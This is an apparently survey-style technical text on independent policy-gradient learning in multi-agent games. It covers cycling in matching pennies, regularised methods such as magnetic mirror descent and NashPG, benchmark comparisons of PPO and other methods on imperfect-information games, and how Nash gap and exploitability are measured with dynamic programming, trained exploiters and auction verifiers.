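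The average of the policies over a cycle is close to the equilibrium, so in a matrix game one can use the average. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich point out in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that this depends on convexity, which Markov games lack. Averaging is also awkward with neural networks, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their behaviour.

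Another fix is the extragradient method, in which both players take a trial step, measure their gradients there, return to where they were, and take the real step with the new gradients. In matching pennies, each step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by $1-16\eta^2+256\eta^4$, which is below 1 for any step size $\eta$ under 1/4, so the players spiral towards it. Daskalakis and colleagues also saw the method converge in small zero-sum Markov games, in one case slowly and with oscillations. They could not prove that it always converges, because the condition behind the usual proofs fails even in a game with one state.

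### A game with no hill to climb

Matching pennies has no potential. When the players use deterministic policies and switch one at a time, each switch gains 2 for the player who makes it. After four switches they are back where they began, and their gains add up to 8. A potential would have to rise by the same total, but its changes around any loop add up to 0, so none can exist, as with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The players are therefore not both following the gradient of one function, and the argument that rules out cycles in Markov potential games does not apply.

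The difference also shows up close to a mixed equilibrium. In the stag hunt, if either hunter raises its probability of Stag by a small amount, the other's gradient rises by 12 times that amount. The two effects are always equal when both players' gradients are partial derivatives of a single function. In matching pennies the effects are 4 and −4, because one player gains by matching and the other by mismatching. This is why the hunters' policies move from near their mixed equilibrium to a corner, while the pennies players' policies cycle around theirs.

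### How far the negative results reach

Policy gradient can also fail to converge outside coin games. *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) studies a standard model from control engineering. The state is a list of numbers, such as a vehicle's position and speed, that changes linearly with the players' actions. Each player chooses its action as a linear function of the state and tries to minimise a quadratic cost that depends on the state and its own effort. With one player, policy gradient provably finds the optimum.

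With several players, the points where all gradients vanish are still exactly the Nash equilibria. But at some of these equilibria, learning pulls policies in along some directions and pushes them away along others. The starting points that lead to such an equilibrium have zero total volume, so randomly initialised learners almost surely don't converge to it, even if they start very close and take tiny steps.

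Mazumdar and colleagues searched for such games by randomly drawing 1,000 two-player games with a two-dimensional state for each parameter setting. Depending on the setting, 0% to 25% of the games had an equilibrium of this kind. In two of them, learners that started within 0.25 of the equilibrium moved away and ended in a cycle around it. The average over the cycle was not the equilibrium either, so averaging would not have helped here.

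This result concerns plain simultaneous gradient steps in general-sum games. It extends to noisy gradient estimates and to actor-critic methods that follow the same dynamics on average. Zero-sum games of this type cannot have such equilibria, and gradient learners that start near an equilibrium in these games always converge. In *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019), Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi prove convergence from any stabilising start when the players update in turn, as leader and follower, and the leader uses natural gradient.

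Other learning rules might do better than gradient steps, but uncoupled rules have limits too. Learning dynamics are uncoupled when each player's update may depend on everyone's current policy and on its own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Decentralised policy gradient is uncoupled. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that for some families of games with unique equilibria, no uncoupled continuous-time dynamics converge to the equilibrium in every game of the family. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) restates the theorem and the three-player game behind it.

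The proof uses the fact that a player's probabilities at a mixed equilibrium depend on the other players' payoffs, because they must make those players indifferent. Slightly changing another player's payoffs therefore shifts the first player's equilibrium probabilities, even though its own payoffs stay the same. An uncoupled rule cannot react to that change. So a rule that rests at all these equilibria must leave the player's policy unchanged, whatever that policy is, as long as the others hold their equilibrium probabilities.

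So no player corrects its own deviations. The matrix describing how each policy's movement responds to each policy has a zero diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to zero. Nearby policies converge to an equilibrium exponentially only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, which is impossible when the eigenvalues sum to zero.

The theorem assumes that a player keeps no internal variables other than its policy. Toonsi and Shamma (2025), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, give players extra ones, such as a running forecast of their payoffs. For any finite game with an isolated equilibrium in which every player plays every action with positive probability, they construct uncoupled dynamics of this kind that converge to it from nearby starting points. They also show that no single rule works for every game, by constructing pairs of games where any rule that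 learns the mixed equilibrium of one can never learn that of the other.

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) drops the restriction to uncoupled rules and lets the dynamics depend on all the payoffs. Even so, for some games, play under any continuous rule without randomness or memory fails to end at an equilibrium from some starting points. With payoffs between 0 and 1, a version of the result covers approximate equilibria with $\varepsilon$ up to about 0.09. For exact equilibria, the proof needs a degenerate game, and it uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors with a continuum of equilibria. Non-degenerate games have a rule that reaches an equilibrium from every starting point, but constructing it may take exponential time.

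These results concern the hardest games. According to *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023), simple best-response play, in which players sometimes keep their old action, converges almost surely to an equilibrium without randomisation in most many-player games that have one. The exceptions become exponentially rare as players are added. Some random uncoupled rules do reach approximate equilibria in every game, but *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that, for some fixed accuracy, any uncoupled rule that does so needs a number of rounds exponential in the number of players, even if each has only two actions.

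Since Nash equilibria are so hard to reach, one can ask for less. An agent's regret is the reward it would have earned with the best fixed policy in hindsight, minus the reward it did earn. In one-shot games, simple algorithms drive every agent's average regret to zero. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, show that this fails once the game has states. They prove three things about general-sum Markov games:

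- With two players whose policies depend only on the current state, no polynomial-time algorithm gives every player vanishing average regret. This assumes that no fast algorithm exists for PPAD, a class of problems that includes finding Nash equilibria.
- With three players, the same holds even if policies may depend on the whole history, under a slightly stronger assumption.
- If the agents have to discover the game by playing it, the number of episodes they need grows exponentially with the number of players. This needs no assumption about computational complexity.

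The results for two and three players hold even if a central algorithm knows the game and chooses every agent's policy. The result on the number of episodes also covers a central algorithm, but one that has to learn the game by playing it. A central controller therefore does not help if the agents still randomise separately in each episode. Shared randomness does help, as in V-learning, an existing method in which agents learn independently and use shared random bits only at the end, to extract a weaker kind of equilibrium. Foster and colleagues' results do not rule out learning by agents whose regret counts only deviations to policies that ignore history, or learning from samples with few players. They also concern worst-case games, so they do not contradict the convergence proofs for Markov potential games.

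### Competitive games in which independent learners converge

Daskalakis and colleagues prove convergence for two-player zero-sum Markov games in which each player sees only the state, its own actions and its own rewards. Both players use ordinary policy gradient with some random exploration, but one takes much smaller steps than the other. For a target error $\varepsilon$, the slow player's step size is of order $\varepsilon^{10.5}$ and the fast player's is of order $\varepsilon^{6}$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants, the fast player's steps are about 30,000 times larger.

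The fast player then stays close to a best response, so the slow player is in effect climbing a fixed function, its payoff against a best-responding opponent. The number of episodes needed is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and in the size of the game, and it also depends on how hard the states are to reach.

The guarantee covers only the slow player, as matching pennies shows. Suppose the step sizes are tiny and the first player learns 100 times more slowly than the second. Their strategies then cycle in long, thin ellipses. The first player's probability of heads ends up swinging between 45% and 55%, so even the best opponent wins at most 0.1 per game from it on average. The second player keeps swinging between always playing heads and always playing tails.

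Getting good policies for both players requires training twice, swapping the roles the second time. The players must also agree beforehand on which of them is slow. The guarantee holds on average over the slow player's policies during training, not for the last one.

Zero-sum games are also easier when one player alone controls the transitions. Suppose a patrol boat moves between harbours and each night a smuggler picks a harbour to land in. The smuggler's choice does not move the boat, so only the boat's policy determines how often the game visits each state. If we describe that policy by the frequency $\lambda(s,a)$ of each state and action, the boat's expected payoff is

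$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a,b}\lambda(s,a)\,\pi_2(b\mid s)\,r(s,a,b)$$

This is linear in $\lambda$ and in the smuggler's policy $\pi_2$, as in a matrix game, so averaging works again if the boat averages its frequencies. Plain gradient steps can still cycle, since matching pennies is a single-state game of this kind.

Games with a small competitive part mostly behave like potential games. Consider a stag hunt with a side bet, in which the second hunter pays the first an amount $s$ if they choose the same prey and receives $s$ if they choose differently. By deviating alone from either equilibrium, the second hunter gains $2s$ from the bet but loses 11 from the hunt at Hare–Hare and 1 at Stag–Stag. Hare–Hare therefore remains an equilibrium for $s$ up to 5.5, and Stag–Stag only for $s$ below 0.5. For small bets, learners still converge to the two corners. Near a mixed equilibrium, a small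 competitive part can matter more, which is one reason guarantees for Markov α-potential games, such as Etesami's, retain an error term that more training does not remove.

### Adding a pull to the payoffs

Payoff regularisation changes the objective instead of the step sizes. Each agent maximises

$$J_i(\pi) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \rho_i)$$

where $\rho_i$ is a reference policy, $\alpha$ is the strength of the pull, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. If the reference gives every action the same probability, this amounts to the familiar entropy bonus.

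Take matching pennies with an entropy bonus. Near the equilibrium the bonus adds $-4\alpha x$ to the first player's gradient and $-4\alpha y$ to the second's, so with tiny steps

$$\dot x = 4y - 4\alpha x, \qquad \dot y = -4x - 4\alpha y$$

The terms that make the players circle still cancel when we compute the change in $x^2+y^2$, but the new terms do not, so it shrinks at a rate of $8\alpha$ times its size. Each player's gradient now includes a pull towards the middle that depends on its own position, whereas the original gradient depended only on the other player's. With finite steps, the players also drift outward, and the inward pull is stronger only if $\eta < \alpha/(2+2\alpha^2)$. At $\alpha=0.2$ and $\eta=0.01$, the players' distance from the middle falls from 0.1 to 0.001 in about 640 steps.

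In matching pennies, the bonus pulls the learners toward the Nash equilibrium because that equilibrium is the uniform policy. Suppose instead that the first player wins 3 when both show heads, wins 1 when both show tails, and loses 1 otherwise. In the Nash equilibrium of this game, both players show heads a third of the time. The bonus moves the resting point away from there to a quantal response equilibrium, where better actions are more likely but worse ones keep some probability. Regularised learning therefore does not contradict Hart and Mas-Colell's result, because the learners settle at a point other than the Nash equilibrium.

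The table gives the resting point for several regularisation strengths. Its last column gives the exploitability, the amount best-responding opponents gain against these policies, averaged over the two sides.

| Pull | First player shows heads | Second player shows heads | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards uniform, $\alpha=1$ | 46.6% | 31.1% | 0.155 |
| Towards uniform, $\alpha=0.2$ | 35.9% | 31.4% | 0.045 |
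| Towards uniform, $\alpha=0.05$ | 33.9% | 32.8% | 0.012 |
| $\alpha=1$, reference reset once | 36.9% | 26.7% | 0.103 |
| $\alpha=1$, reference reset five times | 33.4% | 34.4% | 0.022 |
| None (Nash equilibrium) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |

There are two ways to remove the bias. Annealing lowers $\alpha$ during training, which moves the learners down the first three rows. But as $\alpha$ falls, the pull towards equilibrium weakens, so the learners converge more slowly and need smaller steps.

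The alternative keeps $\alpha$ fixed and moves the reference. Each time the players settle, their resting point becomes the new reference. This point stops moving only at a Nash equilibrium, where the pull toward the reference vanishes. The reference is also a form of memory, like the internal variables that Toonsi and Shamma add.

Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), which DeepMind used to train an agent for the board game Stratego, moves the reference. According to *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026), it puts the pull into the rewards:

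$$r_i - \alpha\log\frac{\pi_i(a_i)}{\rho_i(a_i)} + \alpha\log\frac{\pi_{-i}(a_{-i})}{\rho_{-i}(a_{-i})}$$

Each player pays for straying from its reference and receives what the opponent pays, so the game remains zero-sum.

*Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2025) combines regularisation with unequal learning speeds. The regulariser penalises one player for concentrating its visits on few states and actions, so that player's best response is unique and changes smoothly with the opponent's policy. The players find an approximate equilibrium in a polynomial number of steps if they update in turn with different step sizes, or if one nearly finishes its response before the other moves. The result covers objectives that depend on visit frequencies, for which no ordinary value function exists.

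### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota and colleagues introduced magnetic mirror descent in 2023 as a single update that contains the pull. At each decision point, the new policy solves

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi \; \Big\{ \sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a) \;-\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)}{\eta} \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho) \Big\}$$

where $q(a)$ is the action's estimated return. The first term seeks reward, the second limits the size of the step, and the third pulls towards the reference, here called the magnet. The problem has an explicit solution:

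$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \;\propto\; \big[\,\pi_t(a)\;\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\;e^{\eta q(a)}\,\big]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}$$

Without the magnet ($\alpha=0$), this is the natural gradient update, which accumulates every past return with full weight. With the magnet, the exponent is below 1, so the weight on old returns decays. The returns a player got from heads 500 steps ago then have little effect on its current policy, and the cycling dies out.

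With a fixed magnet, the method converges only to the regularised equilibrium, so its exploitability stays above zero (*NashDreamer*, 2026). In practice, researchers anneal $\alpha$ or move the magnet, and both lead to a Nash equilibrium if the update works on strategies for the whole game. Deep learning methods update each decision separately, which has less theoretical support but gives good results.

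### Seven methods on five large games

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, noticed that PPO has the same three ingredients, since it maximises return, usually includes an entropy bonus and limits the size of each policy update. Yet PPO mostly appeared as a losing baseline in papers on games with hidden information, and they suspected that nobody had tuned it properly.

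Testing this requires an exact measure of success on games of a realistic size. Researchers had mostly used tiny games, such as a simplified poker with 936 decision situations, or played agents against each other, which gives results that are hard to interpret when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Rudolph and colleagues wrote code that computes exact exploitability in 30 to 90 seconds for five two-player games with 6 to 27 million decision situations. One is Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player. The other four are tic-tac-toe and 3-by-3 Hex with hidden moves, each in two versions. In one version a player who tries an occupied cell tries again, and in the other the player loses the turn.

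They tested each of seven methods with 50 random hyperparameter settings on every game, running each setting with three seeds for 10 million steps per run. They then reran the best five settings with ten new seeds, to avoid favouring settings that had done well by luck. The experiments took 7,000 training runs and more than 345,000 hours of processor time.

| Method | Where it comes from | Result over the five games |
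|---|---|---|
| PPO, PPG, magnetic mirror descent | Generic policy gradient | Lowest exploitability overall, roughly level with one another |
| R-NaD | Policy gradient with a moving reference | Close in a few cases, usually worse |
| NFSP | Fictitious play: respond to the average of past policies | Close in a few cases, usually worse |
| PSRO | Double oracle: respond to the best mixture of past policies | Mostly far behind, though some runs solved one Hex variant |
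| ESCHER | Counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard approach in poker | Far behind on every game |

Matches between the trained agents gave a similar ranking. So the methods built on fictitious play, double oracle or regret minimisation showed no advantage over generic policy gradient, despite their stronger guarantees in small games.

The comparison shows that regularised policy gradient is enough, but it gives no support to unregularised policy gradient, so I would not read it as showing that cycles are harmless. For all three generic methods, tuning of the entropy strength started from the value that Sokota and colleagues had found effective, which is higher than is usual with a single agent.

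Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They expected this result and tuned the competing methods themselves, so they published every run. Four of the five games are similar. Only one method from each competing family was tested, although dozens of variants exist, especially of PSRO. Training for 10 million steps may also be too short, because all the methods were still improving at that point in preliminary tests.

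### Moving the reference in PPO

R-NaD's poor results in that comparison seemed to be evidence against moving the reference policy. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NashPG*, argue that R-NaD's update rule caused them. Their theoretical method runs magnetic mirror descent until it converges, makes the result the new reference, and repeats. They prove that each round brings the players' policies strictly closer to equilibrium, in a suitable measure of distance, and that the policies converge to an equilibrium.

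The practical version, NashPG, is PPO with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is reset after a fixed number of updates. It differs from independent PPO by about 20 lines of code. It has no convergence proof, because it doesn't fully converge between resets and it applies the penalty separately at each decision.

In small poker games, intermediate regularisation strengths worked best. Weaker regularisation let noise disturb the learners, while stronger regularisation slowed NashPG and left magnetic mirror descent, which uses a fixed magnet, further from equilibrium. With the strength at 0.2, Yu, Liu and colleagues saw no divergence in seven games, up to no-limit Texas hold'em. In direct matches, NashPG clearly beat magnetic mirror descent at hold'em, but its margin in Liar's Dice and Battleship was within one standard deviation of zero. The researchers also found that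 replacing R-NaD's own update rule with PPO sometimes hurt performance in the smallest games but removed most of R-NaD's disadvantage in the larger ones.

An entropy bonus also has a problem that gets worse in larger games, because it rewards all actions equally, including hopeless ones. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) uses a moving average of the network's own weights as the reference, updating it slightly after each PPO step. As the policy stops choosing bad actions, so does the reference.

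The tests used small games with an obstacle added. In one version of rock-paper-scissors, players choose by walking to a square on a grid, and forfeit if they are not on one of the choice squares when time runs out. With an annealed entropy bonus, the agents at first kept forfeiting because the bonus pushed them to move randomly. Once the bonus was weak enough for them to reach the squares, it was too weak to make them mix their choices, so they settled close to a single choice, which an opponent can exploit. PPO with the moving average reached low exploitability within 2 million steps, while one annealing schedule learned nothing for about 7 million and another stayed highly exploitable. On plain rock-paper-scissors, which has no clearly bad moves to avoid, the methods performed similarly.

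*GARIP* (2026) uses a running average of the policy as its reference and reports an exploitability of 0.076 in Kuhn poker, against 0.30 for R-NaD and 0.54 for magnetic mirror descent without annealing. These figures come from default settings, and R-NaD caught up with GARIP on random matrix games after tuning, so I would put little weight on the size of the gap.

Exploration aids can also move the point where learners settle. Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026, *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*) start some training episodes in the middle of recorded games, so the agents don't have to learn how to reach those positions. When players have hidden information, this changes what they can reasonably believe. If the recorded positions contain more strong hands than the real game does, for example, players learn to fold too often.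 Marking the artificial starts with a flag in the observation greatly reduces the bias, because the network can then learn a separate policy for each kind of episode.

### Noise that does not fade at a mixed equilibrium

Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, found another reason why PPO struggles near mixed equilibria. PPO estimates an action's advantage with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which adds up value-prediction errors over the rest of the episode. These errors depend partly on which later actions the players happen to draw, and this makes the estimate noisy. With a single agent the noise fades as the policy becomes nearly deterministic, but at a mixed equilibrium it persists because the players must keep randomising.

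Suppose that in matching pennies the first player chooses secretly and the second chooses afterwards. At the equilibrium, the first player's true advantage from choosing heads is 0, but the estimate from a single game is +1 or −1, depending on the second player's coin, even if the critic's values are all exact. Fan and Farina train a critic that takes in the full state and scores each action, then average over the actions a player might have drawn instead of using the one it did draw, which makes the estimate in this example 0.

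On three of Rudolph and colleagues' five games, Fan and Farina's method was more than 15% less exploitable than PPO (with a local or a shared critic), PPG and magnetic mirror descent, and used about 5% more computation. Fan and Farina had tuned these baselines to do better than in Rudolph and colleagues' runs. The method also beat the previous best agent at the Chinese card game Dou Dizhu. It keeps the usual entropy bonus, so it supplements regularisation rather than replacing it. It has no convergence guarantee for neural networks, and its critic needs full information during training, so learning is not fully decentralised.

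### Settling on the worse equilibrium

Nearly all of this evidence comes from two-player zero-sum games. In these games, every equilibrium gives a player the same value, so a learner that settles at one has done as well as it can against a perfect opponent. This isn't guaranteed in other games, and Yu, Liu and colleagues describe choosing between equilibria as an extra difficulty for any extension of NashPG.

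The stag hunt shows how serious it is. With an entropy bonus of strength $\alpha$, the hunters rest where each plays Stag with a probability $\theta$ that satisfies

$$\alpha\,\log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta} = 12\theta - 11$$

If $\alpha$ is above about 0.196, this equation has only one solution, and the hunters reach it from every starting point. They play Stag 33% of the time at $\alpha=10$, 13% at $\alpha=5$, and 0.4% at $\alpha=2$. As the designer gradually reduces the bonus, they follow this solution down to Hare–Hare. A resting point near Stag–Stag appears only once $\alpha$ falls below 0.196, and by then the hunters almost always play Hare.

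About 1.4% of random starts led to Stag–Stag without regularisation, but none do when training starts with a strong bonus and slowly removes it. Moving the reference has the same effect because, at $\alpha=1$, the hunters first settle at almost pure Hare, and that point becomes the reference for the next round.

A different reference can reverse the pull. With $\alpha=1$ and a fixed reference that hunts the stag 99% of the time, hunters who start at the reference settle at hunting it 99.6% of the time. But to choose that reference, a designer must already know which equilibrium to aim for, and in a large game usually nobody does.

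## Testing whether learned policies are an equilibrium

A flat reward curve can come from a cycle or from a resting point that is not an equilibrium, so trained policies need another test. One test, based on the definition of a Nash equilibrium, is to fix every policy except one agent's, calculate how much that agent could gain by changing its policy, and repeat this for each agent.

### Nash gap and exploitability

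The most that agent $i$ can gain by changing only its own policy is

$$g_i(\pi) = \max_{\pi_i'} J_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - J_i(\pi)$$

This is never negative, because the agent can always keep the policy it has. *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient* defines the Nash gap as the largest of these gains:

$$\text{Nash gap}(\pi) = \max_i\, g_i(\pi)$$

A joint policy $\pi$ is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium exactly when its Nash gap is at most $\varepsilon$. The Nash gap is the largest of the gains $g_i(\pi)$, where $g_i(\pi)$ is the most that agent $i$ can gain by changing only its own policy. Other researchers sum the gains, $\sum_i g_i(\pi)$, and often call the result NashConv.

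The maximum and the sum of what each agent could gain by changing only its own policy are zero at the same policies, and with $n$ agents the sum is at most $n$ times the maximum. When one hunter plays Stag and the other Hare, the stag hunter could gain 11 and the hare hunter 1, so the maximum is 11 and the sum is 12. The difference matters more in large groups. If each of a thousand agents could gain 0.01, the maximum is 0.01 and the sum is 10.

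In a two-player zero-sum game the players' current payoffs cancel, which simplifies the sum:

$$g_1(\pi) + g_2(\pi) = \max_{\pi_1'} J_1(\pi_1', \pi_2) + \max_{\pi_2'} J_2(\pi_1, \pi_2')$$

Exploitability is usually half the Nash gap, although some papers don't halve it. Halving gives the average payoff of a perfect opponent that plays once in each role. Suppose the first player in matching pennies shows heads 60% of the time and the second shows heads half the time. The second player could win an average of 0.2 per game by always showing tails, and the first cannot gain anything by changing strategy, so the Nash gap is 0.2 and the exploitability is 0.1.

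### Three pairs of hunters

For the stag hunt, the whole test fits in a small table:

| Policies | Each hunter earns | Best reply earns | Nash gap | Sum of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both play Hare | 1 | 1 (Hare) | 0 | 0 |
| Both play Stag | 4 | 4 (Stag) | 0 | 0 |
| Both play Stag half the time | −0.5 | 2 (Hare) | 2.5 | 5 |

In the last row, the hunter earns −0.5 against a partner who chooses by coin toss and would earn 2 by playing Hare, so the gap is 2.5.

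The gap can grow during learning. If both hunters play Stag with the same probability $\theta$, and $\theta$ is below 11/12, each could gain $\theta(11 - 12\theta)$ by switching to Hare. At a starting value of $\theta = 0.9$, the gap is only 0.18. As gradient learning moves the hunters towards Hare–Hare, the gap rises to about 2.5 near $\theta = 0.46$ before falling to zero. The starting policies were already an approximate equilibrium, and training until the gap reaches zero lowers each hunter's expected payoff from 2.62 to 1.

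### Solving one agent's problem exactly

When all other policies stay fixed, the remaining agent faces the averaged Markov decision process from the first section. Dynamic programming solves it by repeatedly updating a value for every state:

$$V_i(s) \leftarrow \max_{a_i} \Big[ \bar r_i(s,a_i) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \bar P_i(s' \mid s,a_i)\, V_i(s') \Big]$$

Once the values stop changing, $V_i$ gives the best return that agent $i$ can get from each state. The same recursion, with the agent's current policy in place of the maximum, gives the return $V_i^\pi$ it gets now. The gain is the difference, averaged over starting states:

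$$g_i(\pi) = \sum_s \rho(s)\,\big[V_i(s) - V_i^\pi(s)\big]$$

The procedure then restores agent $i$'s trained policy and moves on to the next agent. For $n$ agents, it solves $n$ separate single-agent problems and never runs two best responses together.

This test detects the failure of the agent from the first section, which always goes left and has a zero gradient. Dynamic programming gives the state on the right a value of 1, because the best action there earns 1, so the first state has a value of $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the Nash gap is 0.99, although the learning curve is flat.

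The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of states, since each round of updates has to cover all of them. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, about 920 rounds bring the error below 0.01. Averaging over the other agents adds computation, because the number of their joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

Rudolph and colleagues' fast code handles games with up to 27 million decision situations, but many games of interest are far larger. A small three-player version of Liar's Poker has about $10^{17}$ states, and visiting each once at a billion states per second would take about three years. Go has about $10^{172}$ states. Researchers therefore tend to compute exploitability on small games and play matches on large ones, as Yu and colleagues did with NashPG.

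Hidden information also complicates the best-response calculation. Suppose the first player in matching pennies chooses secretly, the second player chooses afterwards, and both show heads half the time. Neither can gain by changing policy, so the gap is zero. But if the state in the calculation includes the first player's coin, the second player's computed best response wins every round, for a false gain of 1. A correct calculation groups the situations a player cannot tell apart into information sets, weights the situations in each set by how likely the other policies and chance make them, and picks one action for the whole set. The number of information sets grows as the history of moves gets longer. Memory in the other agents causes a similar complication, because whatever they remember becomes part of the state.

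### Training an exploiter

When exact computation is out of reach, researchers freeze the trained policies, train a new agent in one agent's place, and measure how much more it earns. If this exploiter ends up with policy $\hat\pi_i$, the estimated gain is

$$\hat g_i = J_i(\hat\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - J_i(\pi) \;\le\; g_i(\pi)$$

The inequality holds because no policy earns more than the best response. A clearly positive result therefore proves that the policies are not an equilibrium. A result near zero may mean that they are an equilibrium, or that the exploiter learned badly. For example, against a hunter who plays Stag half the time, an exploiter that has learned to play Hare only 60% of the time gains 0.5, though the true gap is 2.5.

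The exploiter can also fail for the same reason as the agent it tests. If it learns by exact policy gradient and starts as a copy of the agent that always goes left, its gradient is also zero, so it gains nothing even though the Nash gap is 0.99. An exploiter that starts with random behaviour goes right half the time at first and soon finds the better action.

Training several exploiters gives a tighter bound than training one, because each exploiter's gain is a lower bound and the largest can be used. Varying the algorithms and random seeds makes it less likely that all the exploiters fail in the same way. Returns come from a finite number of episodes, so the largest of several estimated gains tends to be too high, by about 0.85 standard errors for three equally good exploiters. Choosing the best exploiter on one set of episodes and measuring its gain on another removes this bias.

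Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used exploiters to test Solly, an agent for Liar's Poker. In this game each player holds a private hand of digits, and players take turns bidding on how many times a digit appears across all hands. The final bidder collects one unit from every opponent if the bid is correct and pays one to each if it is not. Solly learned by playing itself with R-NaD, the method with a moving reference policy. In the game with three players and three digits each, the researchers froze Solly at different points in training, put copies of it in two seats, and trained an exploiter in the third. They trained a separate exploiter for each seat for a million steps, using a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network.

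The exploiters won about 1 unit per round against a Solly with only 10,000 training steps, and about 0.25 against later versions. An exploiter that won every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units per round. The game is zero-sum, so three copies of Solly average zero over the seats, and the exploiters' average winnings equal their average gain from deviating. The gains in the three seats therefore add up to at least 0.75, apart from sampling noise, and the Nash gap is at least 0.25.

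So Solly is not at an equilibrium, but it is less clear how far it moved towards one. Dewey and colleagues interpret the fall in the score from 1 to 0.25 as a sign that Solly became harder to exploit. The score would also fall if Solly's remaining weaknesses became harder for a DQN to find. Networks with layers four times as wide won no more, so network size was probably not the limit. But every exploiter used the same algorithm, and the researchers describe the score as a lower bound.

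In the two-player game with three digits each, Solly lost 4 units per 100 hands to elite human players over 100 hands, with a standard error of 10. An exploiter won 12 units per 100 hands from it over 1,000 hands, with a standard error of 3. The matches against people were too short to reveal a weakness of this size, because a loss of 12 would have been hard to tell from no loss after 100 hands.

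### Three exploiters and a population

Li, Wang and Jin (2026), in *Mean-Field Diffuser*, vary the algorithm as well. They study up to 10,000 interchangeable agents, each affected by the others only through their overall distribution. All agents use the same policy, so testing one of them is enough:

$$\text{Exploit}_N(\pi) = \sup_{\pi'} \big[ J_1(\pi', \pi, \dots, \pi) - J_1(\pi, \pi, \dots, \pi) \big]$$

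This is the maximum version of the gap, and the sum would be $N$ times larger.

One test freezes $N-1$ agents and trains three replacements for the last one, each with a different initialisation. One replacement uses REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, and another uses PPO. The third picks the action with the highest learned value, without planning further ahead. Each trains for 50,000 episodes, with a check that its return has levelled off. The test then estimates returns over 1,000 episodes and takes the largest gain over the original policy.

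The three exploiters agreed closely. PPO and the greedy policy recovered at least 97% of what REINFORCE found in two environments, and at least 94% in the third, a battle between two teams. A single unlucky run is therefore unlikely to explain the results. The agreement does less to rule out a weakness that all three share. The greedy policy doesn't plan ahead but did almost as well as the two fully trained ones, which may mean that the best deviation needs no planning or that none of the exploiters found one that does.

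The scale of the results is another problem. Li and colleagues divide the gain by $r_{\max}H/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_{\max}$ bounds the size of a reward and $H$ is the planning horizon, and report values below 0.05 for the battle at 10,000 agents. With returns discounted as in their definition, no agent can gain more than $2r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so the normalised value cannot exceed $2/H$, which is 0.02 in the battle, where $H$ is 100. Unless the experiments used a different scale, a value below 0.05 does not rule out any possible gain. Gains in units of reward, reported alongside the agents' actual returns, would be easier to interpret.

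### A verifier for auctions

Unlike an exploiter, which searches for one good deviation, a verifier tries to cover all of them, which is possible in some games with few decisions. *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler, 2023) presents a verifier for games such as auctions that sell several items one after another. Bidders know their own valuations but not those of others, and both valuations and bids can take any value in a range, so there are infinitely many ways to deviate. A different bid in the first auction can also change what everybody does in the second. Even approximate verification is NP-hard in general for games of this kind, so a fast method for all of them is unlikely to exist.

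The method tests one bidder at a time against the others' trained strategies:

1. Divide the range of each signal (what the bidder learns, such as its valuation or an earlier price) and of each bid into a grid. A deviation now assigns one bid from the grid to each cell of signals, which makes it a step function.
2. Simulate the game from millions of random starts. The opponents follow their trained strategies, and at every stage the simulation branches to try every bid on the grid for the bidder under test.
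3. Begin with the last stage. For each cell, average the payoff of each bid over the simulated games that reached the cell, and keep the best bid. Then do the same for the stage before, assuming the best bids afterwards.
4. Subtract the simulated payoff of the learned strategy from the payoff of the best step function. The result estimates the bidder's gain, which Pieroth and colleagues call its utility loss.

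A cell also records the bidder's own earlier signals and bids, so a deviation can use everything the bidder remembers. This makes the number of branches grow quickly with the number of stages. With 64 grid points, two stages need 4,096 branches per start, or more than eight billion simulated games from two million starts. Four stages would need almost 17 million branches per start, so Pieroth and colleagues reduced the grid to 16 points for four-stage games. A two-stage game took about two minutes on one graphics processor, and a four-stage game took about five hours.

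Pieroth and colleagues prove that as the number of simulations and then the fineness of the grid go to infinity, the estimate becomes an upper bound on what the bidder could gain. A trained exploiter offers no such guarantee, however long it trains. The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Signals and actions lie in bounded ranges.
- The signals, the opponents' strategies and the random events change only gradually when earlier actions change. The technical condition is Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a function can change.
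- Payoffs are continuous in the actions.
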